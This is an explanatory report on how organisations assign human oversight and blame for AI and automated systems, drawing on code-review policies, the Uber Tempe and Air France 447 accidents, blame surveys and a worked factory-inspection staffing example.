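Software projects have an advantage over many offices because a change to a program normally has an identifiable submitter. The Linux operating system project's guidance on coding assistants requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code, add their own "Signed-off-by" line and take full responsibility for the contribution. AI agents must not add this line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. LLVM, a project that makes tools for building software, similarly requires contributors to read and review AI-generated material before asking anyone else to.

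The LLVM rule is sensible because it makes contributors check their code before the project's reviewers do. Without it, a contributor could submit code they had not read and leave the reviewers to find the errors. But the rule depends on contributors' honesty, because a reviewer usually can't tell whether the contributor read the code. The reviewer may also look less carefully if the contributor has a good record, as second checkers did in some of the experiments on shared inspection.

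Companies sometimes require more senior review after a failure. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that Amazon, after a series of outages, would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed the newspaper's account of how far AI was involved in the outages. Such a rule lets an experienced person stop a bad change, but it can also create a queue. If eight engineers each submit five changes a day and a proper review takes 15 minutes, the senior engineer needs ten hours a day for reviews, so changes will probably be delayed or approved more quickly than they should be.

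AI laboratories also use a lot of AI-written code. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* that by October 2026 AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This figure measures how much help the AI needed, not how many changes a person read before they took effect. An engineer can steer an agent without reading all the code, and someone may have reviewed the other 12% of changes, which AI produced unaided.

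The distinction will matter more as the 88% falls. A laboratory could let AI write every change alone and still have a person read each one, or it could have people give instructions while nobody reads the results. To show how well it oversees its code, it would need to publish what share of changes people review, how many they reject and how many faults they miss.

### How many agents can one person check?

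The number of agents per person is a poor measure of a supervisor's workload. Wharton's *From Asking to Doing* reports that a growing group of heavy users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work, run three or more agents at once, and that the share of users giving AI a task that would take a person a full working day has grown nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. These figures cover users of one product, and "three or more" does not establish how many agents people typically run or how many anyone can supervise well.

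The number of agents one person can supervise depends mainly on how long it takes to check their work. Suppose each agent finishes a task every hour, and a careful review takes 40 minutes. One person can keep up with one agent but not two, which would require 80 minutes of review every hour. If the tasks were so simple that each review took five minutes, the same person could check the work of 12 agents, with no time left for breaks. A company that sets a fixed ratio, such as five agents to a person, could therefore overload one supervisor and leave another with little to do.

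Faster agents also lower the limit. If the agents in the first example began finishing a task every 20 minutes, each one would create two hours of reviewing every hour. The company would have to slow the agents down, hire more reviewers, make the output easier to check or accept that people would read only part of it. Reading a random sample could be reasonable for work that is easy to correct later, but it would be a bad way to supervise an agent that sends payments.

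### What each person sees and can stop

The people who answer for AI output have very different views of it:

| Setting | Person with the role | What they see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product inspection | The worker on the line | The product and the AI system's assessment | A wrong decision about that product |
| Medicine manufacturing, under the draft EU rules | A trained operator | Some or all of the model's outputs | A decision based on an output |
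| Driverless machinery, under the new EU rules | A remote supervisor | The machine's movements and warnings | The machine |
| Bank loans in the interviews | An employee who explains the result | The approval or refusal | Usually nothing, since the system decides |
| AI governance in a large company | An executive | Mostly what others report | Probably a whole system, after somebody raises a problem |
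| AI agents | An owner or sponsor | Whatever the company shows them | The agent, if they have permission to disable it |
| AI-written code | The submitter | The whole change before it takes effect | The submission |

The person who submits AI-written code and the person who supervises a driverless machine come closest to having authority that matches what they can see. An executive may have more authority than either but be too far from the output to know when to use it. The quality team that approved the medicine company's risk ratings was close enough to see every rating but did not see the pattern across them.

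## When does naming a supervisor move blame without giving control?

A company can make someone answerable for an AI system but give them little chance to see what it is doing or to stop it. If the system then fails, the appointment mainly determines who gets the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares a person in this position to a car's crumple zone, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who has limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

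### How blame reaches the nearest person

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots raised the nose, the aircraft stalled, and the crew failed to recover before it hit the sea about four minutes later. All 228 people on board died. The pilots made a basic mistake, but the cockpit's design made it harder to correct. Neither of the two pilots at the controls could feel that the other was moving the stick the opposite way. The stall warning also stopped when the readings became too extreme for the computer to accept, so when the pilots correctly lowered the nose, it started again. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them on this model, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

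American news reports concentrated on the pilots, and Elish argues that aviation rules do too. Under US regulations, the pilot in command is directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does. Regulators also treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it gives that much time and the handover still leads to an accident, the autopilot has met its standard and only the pilot can have failed. A factory could create the same problem if it counted an inspection system as working whenever the system passed doubtful boards to an inspector, without checking whether the inspector had time to judge them.

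The operators at Three Mile Island also made their accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed "human error". But the control room showed the operators the water level only indirectly, through a tank that stayed full while the reactor was losing water.

Some operators escape blame for failures they could not control. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain, and investigators had spent months tracing the cause by the time the accidents became public. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones to form mainly right after a highly publicised accident.

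Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they do not show how often it happens. She also writes about how the public perceives blame, particularly in the United States, rather than about legal liability. The official inquiries into both accidents identified failures of design and management, though these got less attention. Her other main example, a fatal crash in Arizona, is a harder test because an operator may have had enough control to deserve much of the blame.

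### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself struck Elaine Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her. She was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the system went wrong. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign legal fault.

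The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its classification of her changed between vehicle, unknown object and bicyclist, and with each change it discarded her previous positions, so it never determined that she was crossing. Uber had not programmed it to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to then wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm and to let the driver take over. After that second, the system still did not brake hard, because its design allowed emergency braking only if it could prevent a crash, not if it could only make one less severe.

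Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash, looked up one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its data showed she had not touched it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

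The NTSB also found that Uber had contributed to the crash. The company disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere. In a Volvo simulation that assumed ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the staff in each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. The remaining person had to note unusual events on the tablet as well as watch the road.

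Uber had good reason to know that drivers might stop paying attention. The NTSB describes people as "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, particularly when failures are rare. Uber's cars had covered that route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times with the system driving. Each car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. They still caught 18 drivers breaking the company's rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine of them. The investigators found no sign that anybody had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Uber had no safety department, and its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also its safety manager.

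Uber and Vasquez faced very different legal outcomes. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but did not explain why, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). The company had settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme soon after the crash (Fortune, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in Arizona State's law journal, explains that the felony could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

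At the hearing, the prosecutor said that Vasquez "had one job and one job only" (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Her lawyer argued that a crash became certain once Uber put drivers in the cars alone. He told the court, "There's responsibility involving everybody here", and listed Uber, the state government, Herzberg and Vasquez among those responsible (12News).

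Vasquez had a brake pedal, a clear view of the road and enough time to brake, and she chose to watch a television show. She is therefore not a clear example of a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for something outside their control. But Uber also had control. If it had left the Volvo's automatic braking on, the car would probably have stopped or slowed in time even with a distracted driver. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, her inattention and Uber's decision would then each score 1, because changing either alone would have prevented the death.

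If there was any unfairness, it was in how little the criminal process dealt with the company. A prosecutor has to prove a crime, which is harder than showing that a company managed its risks badly, so the decision not to charge Uber may have been correct. Without published reasons, nobody outside the prosecutor's office can judge. Uber also faced some consequences through the settlement. Still, the only person prosecuted was the one sitting closest to the machine, as Elish's theory would predict.

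Uber's later changes show that it could have done more. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

### Whom do observers blame?

Elish's cases come from news coverage and official reports. Several surveys have tested more directly whether people put extra blame on a human who works with AI, and their results seem at first to conflict.

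Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with about 1,800 participants. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful error in handling loans, such as discriminating against applicants, but were not told which member had caused it. They assigned the human between 7 and 14 points more responsibility on a 100-point scale when the other member was an AI system than when it was another human. This held whether participants judged somebody else or imagined themselves as the human. Participants saw the AI system as less autonomous, which statistically accounted for the effect. The researchers had not registered their plans in advance.

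This experiment compared an AI partner with a human one. The experiment in which some managers took less accountability for work by an "AI employee" compared two descriptions of an AI system, so the self-judgements here don't necessarily contradict its result.

Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,653 people in Germany. Each participant read about a physician who examined an image for signs of a tumour with advice from either an AI system or a colleague. They then rated, from 0 to 6, the moral responsibility of the physician, the adviser, the hospital's management, the physician's instructors, the patient, and either the colleague's instructors or the AI system's developers. Participants assigned less total responsibility to humans when the adviser was an AI system. After a wrong diagnosis, for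 example, the total was 13.70 points, compared with 15.77 when the adviser was a colleague.

Respondents gave the physician slightly more responsibility when the adviser was an AI (5.22 points) than when it was a colleague (5.02). The total assigned to humans fell because one of the six parties was no longer human. After a wrong diagnosis, the average per human rose a little, from 2.63 to 2.74. When the physician had followed wrong advice, respondents gave the AI system 2.72 points, much less than the 4.66 they gave a colleague, but they gave its developers 3.56 and also held the hospital's management more responsible.

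A third survey asked American workers about written safety procedures. *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (Tilo, 2026) reports that when an unreviewed AI-written procedure led to a serious injury, 28% of respondents blamed company leaders, 28% blamed the safety department, and only 9% blamed the employee who had handled the document. TRADESAFE, which sells workplace safety equipment, commissioned the poll.

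| | Nyilasy and colleagues | Krügel and colleagues | TRADESAFE's poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest human | A member of a two-person bank team | A physician who makes the final decision | An employee who handled a document |
| Cause of the error | Unclear | Described | An error in the document |
| Comparison | A human team member | A human adviser | A document written by a person, or an AI draft that somebody had reviewed |
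| Result for the nearest human | 7 to 14 points more out of 100 with AI | 0.2 points more out of 6 with AI | Blamed by 9% if nobody had reviewed the AI draft |

The first two studies therefore agree on the direction of the effect on the nearest human and differ mainly in its size. The German increase is equivalent to about 3 points out of 100, possibly because respondents already gave most of the points to the physician, who made the final decision, leaving little room for an increase. In the bank study, nobody knew who had caused the error, so participants had to rely more on their general ideas about people and machines. This explanation is tentative because no study has varied these features one at a time.

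The workers judged a different situation. The employee who handled the document had not taken on the job of checking it, and leaders had let the company use a procedure that nobody had checked, so it was reasonable to blame the leaders. Only 39% blamed leaders or the safety department when somebody had reviewed the AI draft, compared with 56% when nobody had. If the 514 workers were split evenly between the three versions, a gap of 17 points is larger than chance would usually produce. Tilo does not report who received the rest of the blame. If it was the reviewer, adding a review protected the company's leaders from blame even though the document was just as wrong.

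### What an overseer needs

Whether a named supervisor deserves blame depends on what they could have done. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose that a person oversees a system effectively only if they meet four conditions:

- causal power, meaning that they can influence the system in the ways that matter
- epistemic access, meaning that they know enough about the system and the situation
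- self-control, meaning that they can act on their own judgement and keep their attention on the task
- fitting intentions, meaning that they actually want to oversee it well.

The conditions help distinguish Elish's cases. The operators at Three Mile Island could turn the pumps on and off, but because their instruments were misleading, they lacked the knowledge to use that power well. The Air France pilots had the power and, in principle, the information, but the alarms and confusion over the controls made it hard to act on either. Vasquez had the power to stop the car and could have known what was happening by looking up. The long, uneventful rides that Uber had arranged made it hard for anyone to stay attentive, so the company shares responsibility for her failure of self-control. Her choice to stream a show was more a failure of intention, for which she was responsible.

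An employer can provide most of the first two conditions directly, by giving a supervisor a stop button and the right information, but it can only influence the others. After the crash, Uber limited drivers to four hours at the wheel per shift and required a break after two. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that making oversight more satisfying could encourage good intentions, but accepts that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from doing the job badly.

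Making a system safer can also weaken one of the conditions. In *Don't blame me* (2026), Faas, Uth and colleagues had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. The drone got into ten critical situations, such as bad weather, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action. An AI system greyed out unsuitable actions, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the participant. In the first nine situations, it left the correct action available.

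Participants with one option chose correctly more often and decided faster than those with more options, but felt less morally responsible for a crash. Those with two, four or six options did not differ significantly in felt responsibility or performance. Accuracy therefore improved only when the person had almost nothing left to decide. They could still reject every action, but participants did this in fewer than 2% of decisions, and doing so could not resolve the situation.

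Faas and colleagues see a dilemma here, because an organisation may employ an overseer partly to make sure that a human is responsible. But feeling less responsible is a sensible reaction to having less control. If an automatic safeguard reliably prevents crashes, it would be odd to remove it just so that someone feels responsible for them. It would be a mistake, though, to keep the safeguard and still blame the overseer as if they had chosen freely. Participants with only one option felt less responsible, but ratings of the developer's responsibility stayed about the same.

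The last of the ten situations gives a more worrying result. The researchers made every action end in a crash, so no participant could have prevented it. Participants with at least two options still felt more responsible than those with one. They presumably did not know that all their options were bad. An organisation could therefore give a supervisor several buttons that would not help, and the supervisor might sincerely accept the blame. The participants had no expertise in flying drones and nothing real was at stake, so professionals might more easily recognise that none of their options would help.

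### How much does the person contribute?

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), by the engineers Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, offers one way to measure whether a supervisor has any real influence. It treats a person's causal responsibility as the share of uncertainty in the final decision that the machine's output does not explain. That share is zero if the decision can always be predicted from the machine's output, and 100% if the output doesn't help predict it at all.

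The calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a decision that comes out as "reject" with probability *p* and "accept" otherwise, the entropy in bits is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Entropy is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 when both outcomes are equally likely. The person's share is the entropy that remains once the machine's output is known, divided by the entropy of the final decision.

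Suppose a machine recommends rejecting half of all items, and the inspector overrides 2% of its recommendations, whether they are to accept or reject. Half of the final decisions are then also rejections (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.5), so their entropy is 1 bit. Once the machine's recommendation is known, the only uncertainty left is whether the inspector overrode it, which has an entropy of *H*(0.02), or about 0.14 bits. The inspector's share is therefore 0.14/1, or 14%.

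| How often the inspector departs from the machine | Inspector's share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0% |
| 2% of the time | 14% |
| 10% of the time | 47% |
| 50% of the time | 100% |

The inspector's share is much larger than 2% because entropy gives rare events more weight than their frequency alone would. The share also depends on how often the machine rejects items. If the machine rejected only 5% of items and the inspector still departed from it 2% of the time, whether the machine had accepted or rejected the item, the final rejection rate would be 6.8% and the inspector's share would be about 39%. The inspector's habits would be the same, but the final decisions would be easier to predict, so the same departures would make up more of the uncertainty.

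Like the rate at which Spanish police agree with VioGén, this score cannot distinguish good corrections from random ones. Someone who reverses every recommendation scores zero because their decisions are perfectly predictable from the recommendations, and so does an inspector who checks everything and happens to agree. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) ask what responsibility a person has when all their information comes through the system. If the inspector cannot look at the item independently, overruling the machine more often would raise their score without making their decisions better informed.

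The score also cannot determine how much blame someone deserves. A safety driver who never touches the wheel has no measurable influence, whether the controls are broken or the driver is watching television. Broken controls would excuse the driver, but watching television would be a reason for blame. A very low score for a named supervisor is therefore a good reason to examine the role, starting with whether the supervisor could have changed any of the decisions. The original model also leaves out time, including how the need to decide quickly affects people's reliance on the machine. Douer and Meyer compare the model's predictions with what people contributed and how responsible they felt, since all three can differ.

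### Can an oversight rule protect a bad system?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the protection that oversight rules expect of them. He also argues that the rules make matters worse, because an agency can cite its human overseers to justify adopting an inaccurate or unfair algorithm. The rules then give the public what Green calls a "false sense of security" and let the agency avoid answering for harm the algorithm causes.

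Suppose a benefits office wants to buy a system that wrongly refuses 10% of valid claims. The office might have to reject the system or get the vendor to improve it if no human reviewed its decisions, but it may accept the risk if a caseworker can overrule them. If the caseworker catches only a fifth of the wrong refusals, 8% of people with valid claims still lose their money, and the office can blame the caseworker. A rule requiring human supervision would then have done harm if the office would otherwise have rejected the system.

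But an organisation that stops assigning overseers may keep using the system without them. In the benefits office, that would raise wrong refusals back to 10%, and a claimant would have nobody to ask for a correction. Herbert Post, a vice president of TRADESAFE, told Tilo that without a named person to sign off a safety procedure, "the AI got it wrong" becomes the default answer. His company has an interest in safety reviews, but its poll suggests that unclear ownership is common. Only 18% of the workers polled said their workplace had a formal policy on who was accountable for errors in AI-assisted safety documents. Leaders may also overestimate how much checking happens, since 74% of them said someone independently reviewed such documents, compared with 23% of safety professionals.

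Both arguments can be right, because they compare oversight with different alternatives. Green's criticism applies best when an organisation would not risk using the system without a human supervisor to point to. The case for naming a supervisor is stronger when the organisation will use the system anyway. Neither argument justifies treating the appointment as proof that the system is safe.

The NTSB's recommendation to Arizona after the Tempe crash suggests a way to meet Green's criticism while keeping human overseers. Arizona had let Uber test its cars without first requiring it to show that the drivers would stay attentive. The NTSB recommended that the state require every developer to submit a plan for managing the risk of inattentive drivers, including measures to prevent crashes or make them less severe, and that a group of experts evaluate the plan before the state grants a permit.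 Under such a rule, a developer would need to do more than put a person in the driver's seat before testing a car on the road.

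## How could a factory assign the role so that one person can carry it out?

The circuit-board factory can work out whether the job fits into a shift before assigning it to anyone. The numbers in this example are invented, but a real factory could measure each of them. Some of the choices are supported by experiments or long practice, while others are matters of judgement.

### Does the work fit into a shift?

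Suppose a careful look at a board takes 40 seconds. The AI system flags 300 boards per shift, so checking them takes 200 minutes. Those checks can't reveal faulty boards that the system fails to flag, so the inspector also examines a random 2% of the 5,700 unflagged boards. This adds 114 boards and 76 minutes, bringing the total for one line to 4.6 hours of an eight-hour shift. Two lines would take 9.2 hours, so one inspector cannot cover both.

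The inspector needs some of the remaining time for breaks and catching up. A flagged board arrives every 96 seconds on average, so about 19 pile up in the tray during a 30-minute break. The inspector can clear the backlog in about 21 minutes by postponing the sampling.

The 40 seconds is a guess, so the factory should time the work on ordinary shifts. At 70 seconds a board, one line would fill the inspector's whole shift. If the share of flagged boards rose from 5% to 10%, the work would take 472 of the 480 minutes. Lowering the threshold to catch more faults could cause such a rise, so the process engineer should recalculate the inspector's workload before changing the threshold.

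If the inspector passes on nine doubtful boards a shift and each takes five minutes, the shift supervisor spends 45 minutes on them. Releasing the batch might take another 20 minutes and two handovers 30, for a total of 95 minutes for one line. By this estimate, a supervisor could oversee two lines even though an inspector could not check two. The estimate doesn't cover both lines going wrong at once, so the factory would need to name a deputy who can take over one of them.

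### What can a small sample show?

If 0.2% of the unflagged boards are faulty, about 11 faulty boards go unflagged every shift. The inspector's sample contains one of them only every four or five shifts. Sampling therefore catches almost none of these faults, and it would be unfair to blame the inspector or the supervisor for a particular unflagged board that reached a customer.

The sample can show whether the system is getting worse. Suppose the inspector must alert the supervisor after finding two faulty boards in one shift's sample. While the fault rate stays at 0.2%, chance alone will trigger an alert in about 2% of shifts. If a model update raises the rate to 2%, about 67% of shifts will trigger one, so the factory will probably notice within a day or two. A slower decline is much harder to see. If the rate only doubles, 20 shifts of sampling will contain about nine faulty boards instead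 of four or five, which could easily be chance.

These figures optimistically assume that the inspector notices every fault in the sample. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, drew on industrial studies in which inspectors found from 30% to 90% of defects. Inspectors found a smaller share when inspection was passive, when they had several types of defect to look for, and when the defect rate was 1% or less. All three conditions could apply to the unflagged boards. If the inspector notices only half the faults, the chance per shift of an alert after the tenfold rise drops from 67% to about 32%.

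The 2% is a judgement about how much time the factory can spare. A factory installing a new system might reasonably check far more boards in the first few weeks and then cut back.

### What is a second checker worth?

The factory could also have someone recheck the flagged boards. If two checkers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 1% of faults. Swain and Guttmann consider such independence "most unusual" when one person checks another's work, so their handbook includes formulas for how much more likely the second person is to miss something the first person missed.

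Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine these formulas into one (THERP is the name of the handbook's method). If the second checker alone would miss a share *m* of faults, and *a* is the degree of dependence from 0 to 1, then the chance that the second checker misses a fault the first has missed is

*a* + (1 − *a*)*m*.

The handbook uses five values of *a*. For two checkers who each miss 10% on their own, they give these results:

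| Dependence | *a* | Second checker misses what the first missed | Both miss the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10% | 1% |
| Low | 1/20 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 23% | 2.3% |
| High | 1/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

Swain and Guttmann recommend assuming high dependence between successive checkers and giving no credit for a third checker on a routine task. Later checkers do not expect to find anything and may regard the job as "make-work".

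Checkers become more dependent on each other when they work close together in time and place, and when they have similar training, status and responsibilities. Trust in a reliable colleague also increases dependence, as it did in some of the experiments on shared checking. So does repeating the same method. Swain and Guttmann give the example of a taxpayer who adds up a column of figures, then checks the total by adding in the same direction. A badly written 3 that looked like an 8 the first time will probably look like an 8 again. Adding in the opposite direction makes the second attempt less dependent on the first, though the 3 could still be misread.

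The formulas look more exact than they are. Swain and Guttmann called their values interim, chose them partly because they gave plausible results, and said that real data should replace them. Yang and Park report that analysts have used the values unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park's estimates come from students operating a simulated nuclear plant, and range from 20% to 100% dependence for the eight pairs of actions they list. Each estimate is based on only one or two trials in which both actions failed. The students were also carrying out successive steps of a procedure, not checking each other, so the factory cannot use the results to choose a value.

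The handbook describes an experiment closer to the factory's case, in which experienced electronics inspectors looked for defects (Harris and Chaney, 1969). The first inspection found 45% of the defects, and the next two each found about another 15%. If the 15% is a share of all the defects, the second inspection missed 40 of every 55 defects the first had left, or 73%. That corresponds to an *a* of about 0.39, between moderate and high dependence. Some of this dependence probably came from defects that were hard for anyone to see. By contrast, the pairs who searched imitation mammograms without seeing each other's answers did about as well as independent checkers would. High dependence therefore seems a cautious assumption for the factory, and perhaps too pessimistic if the factory hides the first inspector's decision from the second.

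Even a highly dependent second checker can be worth having. Suppose 100 of the 300 flagged boards are faulty, and the inspector correctly dismisses the 200 sound boards but also dismisses ten faulty ones. The second checker needs to look only at the 210 dismissed boards, which takes 140 minutes. An independent checker would catch nine of the ten faulty boards, and a highly dependent one would catch four or five. In the same 140 minutes, the factory could instead sample 210 more unflagged boards, which would contain an average of 0.4 faults in total.

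The first inspector might take less care because somebody else will check. With high dependence, the benefit of the second check disappears if the first inspector's miss rate rises from 10% to about 18% (0.18 × 0.55 ≈ 0.10). Swain and Guttmann thought such a large decline would rarely, if ever, happen in nuclear plants. But they were writing before most of the experiments on loafing, so the factory should measure the first inspector's performance before and after adding a second check.

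If the factory has another line with its own inspector, the two inspectors could check each other's work. An inspector who received only dismissed boards would know what the other had decided, so the factory should mix in some boards that the other confirmed as faulty. Rechecking half of the dismissed boards and 20 confirmed ones would take 83 minutes and bring each inspector's day to about six hours of checking. Half is a judgement call that leaves two hours for breaks, handover and questions, whereas rechecking every dismissed board would leave less than one.

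A different kind of test could reduce dependence further. For example, an electrical test might reveal a cracked joint that looks fine to both inspectors. The handbook gives miss rates of 20% for routine checking without a written checklist, 10% for routine checking with one, and 1% for hands-on checking with special measurements. These figures are extrapolated from other industries and from experience in weapons production, so the factory should not count on a 1% miss rate.

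### The assignment

The factory can now write down who does what:

| Task or power | Who has it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Check every flagged board and 114 unflagged ones | One inspector per line | Arithmetic, once the factory has timed the work |
| Recheck half of the dismissed boards without seeing the first decision | The inspector from the other line | Experiments support a second check, mostly with students. The share is judgement |
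| Release the batch | The shift supervisor, after confirming that the checks took place | Judgement |
| Stop the line | Either the inspector or the supervisor, without asking anyone | Practice in nuclear plants |
| Restart the line | The supervisor, with the process engineer's agreement | Practice in nuclear plants, adapted |
| Change the threshold | The process engineer, after recalculating the workload | Judgement |
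| Decide escalated cases | The supervisor for single boards, the engineer for repeated faults | Judgement |
| Record at handover | Model version, threshold, boards still waiting, faults found in recent samples, open questions and who has taken over | Accident investigations and nuclear practice |

The form for each shift lists the supervisor and the deputy by name. A job title would not be enough, because two people on the same shift may both be supervisors, as happened at Texas City. The plant manager has to give the supervisor the power to hold a batch even when a customer is waiting.

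If an inspector checks the boards and a supervisor releases them, the supervisor can ask whether the checks happened without having to defend their own work. The supervisor should have evidence to examine rather than simply relying on the inspector, such as the number of boards the inspector checked, the time spent on them and the results of the second check. If the inspector got through 300 flagged boards in 50 minutes, or ten seconds each, the supervisor has a good reason to hold the batch.

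The same form should limit what the AI system may do. Holmström's template for a delegation contract has separate boxes for authorised actions, prohibited actions, and who may suspend the system and under what conditions. In the factory, the system might be prohibited from changing its own threshold and from scrapping a board without a person's decision. The template also includes the largest loss the system could cause. An engineer filling this in might notice that a bad update could affect all 6,000 boards in a shift, while the sample covers only 114 of the unflagged ones.

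### Comparison with a responsibility chart

Many organisations already use a responsibility chart called RACI, which lists tasks down the side and job titles across the top. The letters stand for responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. UCSF's *Roles and Responsibility Matrix (RACI Chart)*, guidance from a university project office in San Francisco, defines the responsible person as the one who does the work and the accountable person as the one with whom "the buck stops". It requires every task to have a responsible person, discourages having more than one, and suggests a small "r" for people who only help.

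A responsibility chart would prevent the inspector and the supervisor from each thinking that the other was checking the flagged boards. But the chart could list one inspector as responsible for two lines without showing that the work takes 9.2 hours. It also has no letter for the power to stop the line. The University of Essex's *Responsibility matrix* describes a variant, RACI-VS, that comes closer to separating checking from release by adding a verifier and a signatory.

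The letter S means signatory in RACI-VS but support in another version, RASCI. A supervisor who misread it could think they were helping with the release when they were supposed to authorise it. The Open University warns that ambiguity returns if people do not share an understanding of the chart, so it is safer to write "may hold the batch" in full.

There is little direct evidence that such charts improve results. *Clarity of manager roles and performance of R&D multidisciplinary projects* did not test RACI, but it examined 58 projects at a large laboratory in Brazil. Projects whose managers had clearer roles did better technically, but not significantly better on cost, schedule or client satisfaction. The study measured clarity by the share of ten management activities for which each manager felt responsible, so the measure may also reflect how much the managers took on. Managers might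 also remember having more responsibility for projects that succeeded.

### Comparison with a framework for human-AI teams

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026) proposes a more detailed framework for teams that use AI for office and software work. Each AI output must have a named human owner, who need not review all of it personally. The team must plan time for checking, and if there isn't enough, it must change the plan instead of skipping the checks. Any team member can reduce the system's autonomy at once without formal approval, but increasing it takes several cycles of good results. The factory follows the same principles if it bases the assignment on the workload and makes the line easier to stop than to restart.

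Bara's numbers would be much harder for the factory to adopt. For systems that are monitored without a full review, the framework recommends that teams without past data begin by sampling 20% of the output. Sampling 20% of the factory's unflagged boards would take 760 minutes a shift. Checking the flagged boards as well would bring the total to 16 hours, enough to occupy two inspectors with no breaks. Three inspectors could manage it for a few weeks while the factory learned the system's error rate.

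If an error could have serious legal, financial or safety consequences, Bara's rules require a person to review every output, even if the system has a long record of success. For 6,000 boards, this would take nearly 67 hours per shift, or more than eight inspectors. A factory whose boards could start a fire in a heater might decide that the expense is justified. Putting every board through an automatic electrical test might work better, since eight people looking at mostly sound boards would probably miss some faulty ones.

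Bara acknowledges that the thresholds are estimates and that nobody has fully tested the framework in practice. The paper illustrates it with an invented six-person software team. A factory could use the framework as a source of questions, but there is no evidence yet that following it reduces errors. Parts of the assignment in the table also have support, but nobody has compared factories that use the whole arrangement with factories that don't.

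### Planted test boards

The factory could test whether its assignment works by planting boards with known faults among the flagged ones. Bara recommends this kind of test for organisations that already have a well-established system. Six test boards a shift would take the inspector only four minutes. If the inspector caught 108 of the 120 boards planted over 20 shifts, the measured detection rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 83% to 94%. Catching 27 of 30 over five shifts would give the same rate, but the interval would be about 74% to 97%, so a manager should not conclude much from one bad week.

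Running the test safely is the larger burden. Somebody other than the inspector has to prepare the boards, give them plausible fault scores and replace them before inspectors learn to recognise them. A test board that the inspector misses will go into the batch unless somebody retrieves it, so the supervisor must account for all six before release. The results may also overstate how well inspectors catch faults if the planted faults are easier to see than real ones. Old boards returned by customers would make better test boards than ones whose joints an engineer has cracked with a screwdriver.

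Test boards also make individual feedback possible. In the control-room experiments, just expecting feedback on their own results stopped people from loafing, but the sessions were short and nobody's job depended on them. Factory inspectors may see records of their results as surveillance. They might reasonably worry that a manager will use a few misses to justify a dismissal, or that their shift got unusually hard boards. If an AI system scores the inspectors, the factory may also come under the EU's rules for high-risk systems.

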